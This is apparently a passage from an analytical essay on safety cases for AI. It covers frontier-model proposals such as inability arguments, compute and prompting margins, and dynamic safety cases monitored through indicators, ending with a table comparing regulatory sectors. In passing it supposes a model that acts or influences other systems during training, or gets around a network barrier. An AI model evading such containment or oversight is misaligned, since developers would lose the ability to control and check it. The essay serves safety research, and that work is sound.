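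A run of failures suggests a common cause. If the system missed a person in 1% of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of missing them in any given five frames would be one in ten billion. But the network might miss a crouching person for as long as they crouch. The indicator also needs another way to establish that a person was there, such as a second sensor or a human who reviews recordings, because a miss by the network otherwise looks the same as an empty room.

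A precise claim helps the assessor check the case, but it can leave out an important situation. "Detects 99.9% of standing adults" is easy to test but does not cover someone crouching beside the press. The notified body would have to compare the claims with the real workplace before checking the evidence for them.

### General-purpose AI: coverage without a list

A general-purpose AI model can write, program, answer questions and control other software, so its developer usually can't predict what people will use it for. In most countries, developers can change such a model without official permission. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, but no regulator has to approve the release.

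Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers write safety cases for the most capable AI models. Like any safety case, these must state the operational context in which they are valid. Buhl et al. accept that for a widely available model, this context may simply be open-ended use by many people. In their example, anyone with a free online account can use the model.

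That is a declared coverage, but it is hard to compare with evidence. The delivery robot's ten conditions gave about a million combinations, while a model that distinguishes 50,000 tokens could receive 50,000¹⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁷, different requests just ten tokens long. Most would be nonsense, but nobody has a list of the meaningful ones or knows how often people will make each. Developers can sample past conversations, but these come from earlier models, and people may bring new kinds of work to a more capable one. Users can also connect the model to tools that its developer never tested.

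Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model isn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm even if it tries. If true, this claim covers every use, so the developer doesn't have to list them. But the evidence comes from particular tests, so the developer has to infer from the model's failure on those tasks that nobody could get it to succeed at anything comparably dangerous. A better prompt might be enough to prove that inference wrong.

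The sketch deals with change by including a margin. The developer tests for abilities beyond those the model has now, allowing for two kinds of improvement:

- a year of expected progress in prompting and in scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps;
- further training, up to about 10% of the computation used for the original training.

Once either margin is used up, the developer must write a new case. The example model took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, so the second margin would be about 10²⁵ operations. Like the range of the oven's gain, the margins limit how much can change, and they let the developer make small updates without writing a new case each time.

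The amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model has learned, though. A little training on one dangerous subject could matter more than a lot of training on grammar. The margin for a year of progress depends on a forecast, and the developer can't control what users will invent. A more reliable rule would also require a new safety case when tests show a specified gain in a dangerous ability, whatever caused it.

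Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues propose a more continuous approach in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They combine machine-checkable arguments from automated driving with the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 recommends. Software would monitor the indicators, find the claims that a new result affects and help people revise the case. They demonstrate this on a safety case template for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. For example, if the model breaks into a system in a new test, the result could cast doubt on the claim that it lacks this ability, and therefore on the decision to keep it available.

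They concede that the first version of the argument may be wrong, which is especially concerning for severe risks. An indicator also has to detect a problem before it causes harm. If the first sign of a dangerous ability is an attack by a user, the safety case will be updated only after the harm is done.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of this literature starts the safety case too late. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. Many proposals for frontier AI instead start by testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour. By then, the safety case can't influence the choice of training data or training method, which may determine what developers later find.

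The objection is stronger for a model that can act during training or while only its developers have access to it. By the time a case for public release exists, the model may already have used tools or influenced other systems. Buhl and colleagues say that safety cases could inform decisions such as whether to begin a training run, but their paper mainly uses release as its example. A case for a training run would also have a narrower operational context, because the developer controls the computers, tools and network connections and could name them in the case's declared coverage.

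The developer would find it harder to say what stays fixed, because training continually changes the weights. A claim that the model lacks some ability may stop being true within days. A claim that the computers have no route to the internet doesn't depend on the weights in the same way, provided that the model can't find a way around the barrier. The developer would therefore do better to base the case on such barriers, test them against increasingly capable versions of the model, and set points at which training stops until someone has checked the results.

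Feakins and colleagues also criticise splitting the safety case by stage, with a separate "pretraining safety case", for example, because decisions at one stage affect the next. They are right that the stages are connected, but developers still need something to approve before an expensive and possibly dangerous run begins. A single case with a required review at each stage would meet both needs.

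### How the sectors compare

| Sector | What may change without fresh approval | Who decides | Fixed behaviour to show | Covered situations to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Minor changes to the aircraft; no learning in flight under the first ARP6983/ED-324 | The aviation authority, or an approved company for minor changes | The weights stay frozen, and each version meets its performance requirements | Evidence across the declared operational domain, including abnormal conditions |
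| Medical devices, US | Changes in an authorised plan, if the new version meets the plan's criteria | The FDA for the plan, then the manufacturer for each change | The intended use and the criteria for release | Test data that represent the intended patients and uses |
| Road vehicles, US | Most driving software, at federal level | The operator; states may limit where it drives, and NHTSA can act on defects | No federal rule specific to automated driving; UL 4600 asks for a case that stays valid | The operational domain in state permits and in the operator's own case |
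| Road vehicles, UN rules | Software updates that don't affect an approved system | The manufacturer first, then the approval authority if the update affects the approval | The vehicle still meets the approved requirements | The conditions in the approval, such as the type of road and the maximum speed |
| Nuclear, UK | Modifications of low safety significance | The operator, under arrangements that the ONR oversees | For continuous learning, that every possible change is safe | The plant conditions in the safety case |
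| Machinery, EU | Changes that don't affect conformity; under the AI Act, also learning that the provider planned and documented | The manufacturer and, for the relevant components, a notified body | The safety function still meets the requirements | The intended use and foreseeable misuse of the machine |
| General-purpose AI | In most places, any change, though some laws require a report | The developer | Under Buhl and colleagues' proposal, that dangerous abilities stay below set limits within a margin | Open-ended use, which tests can only sample |
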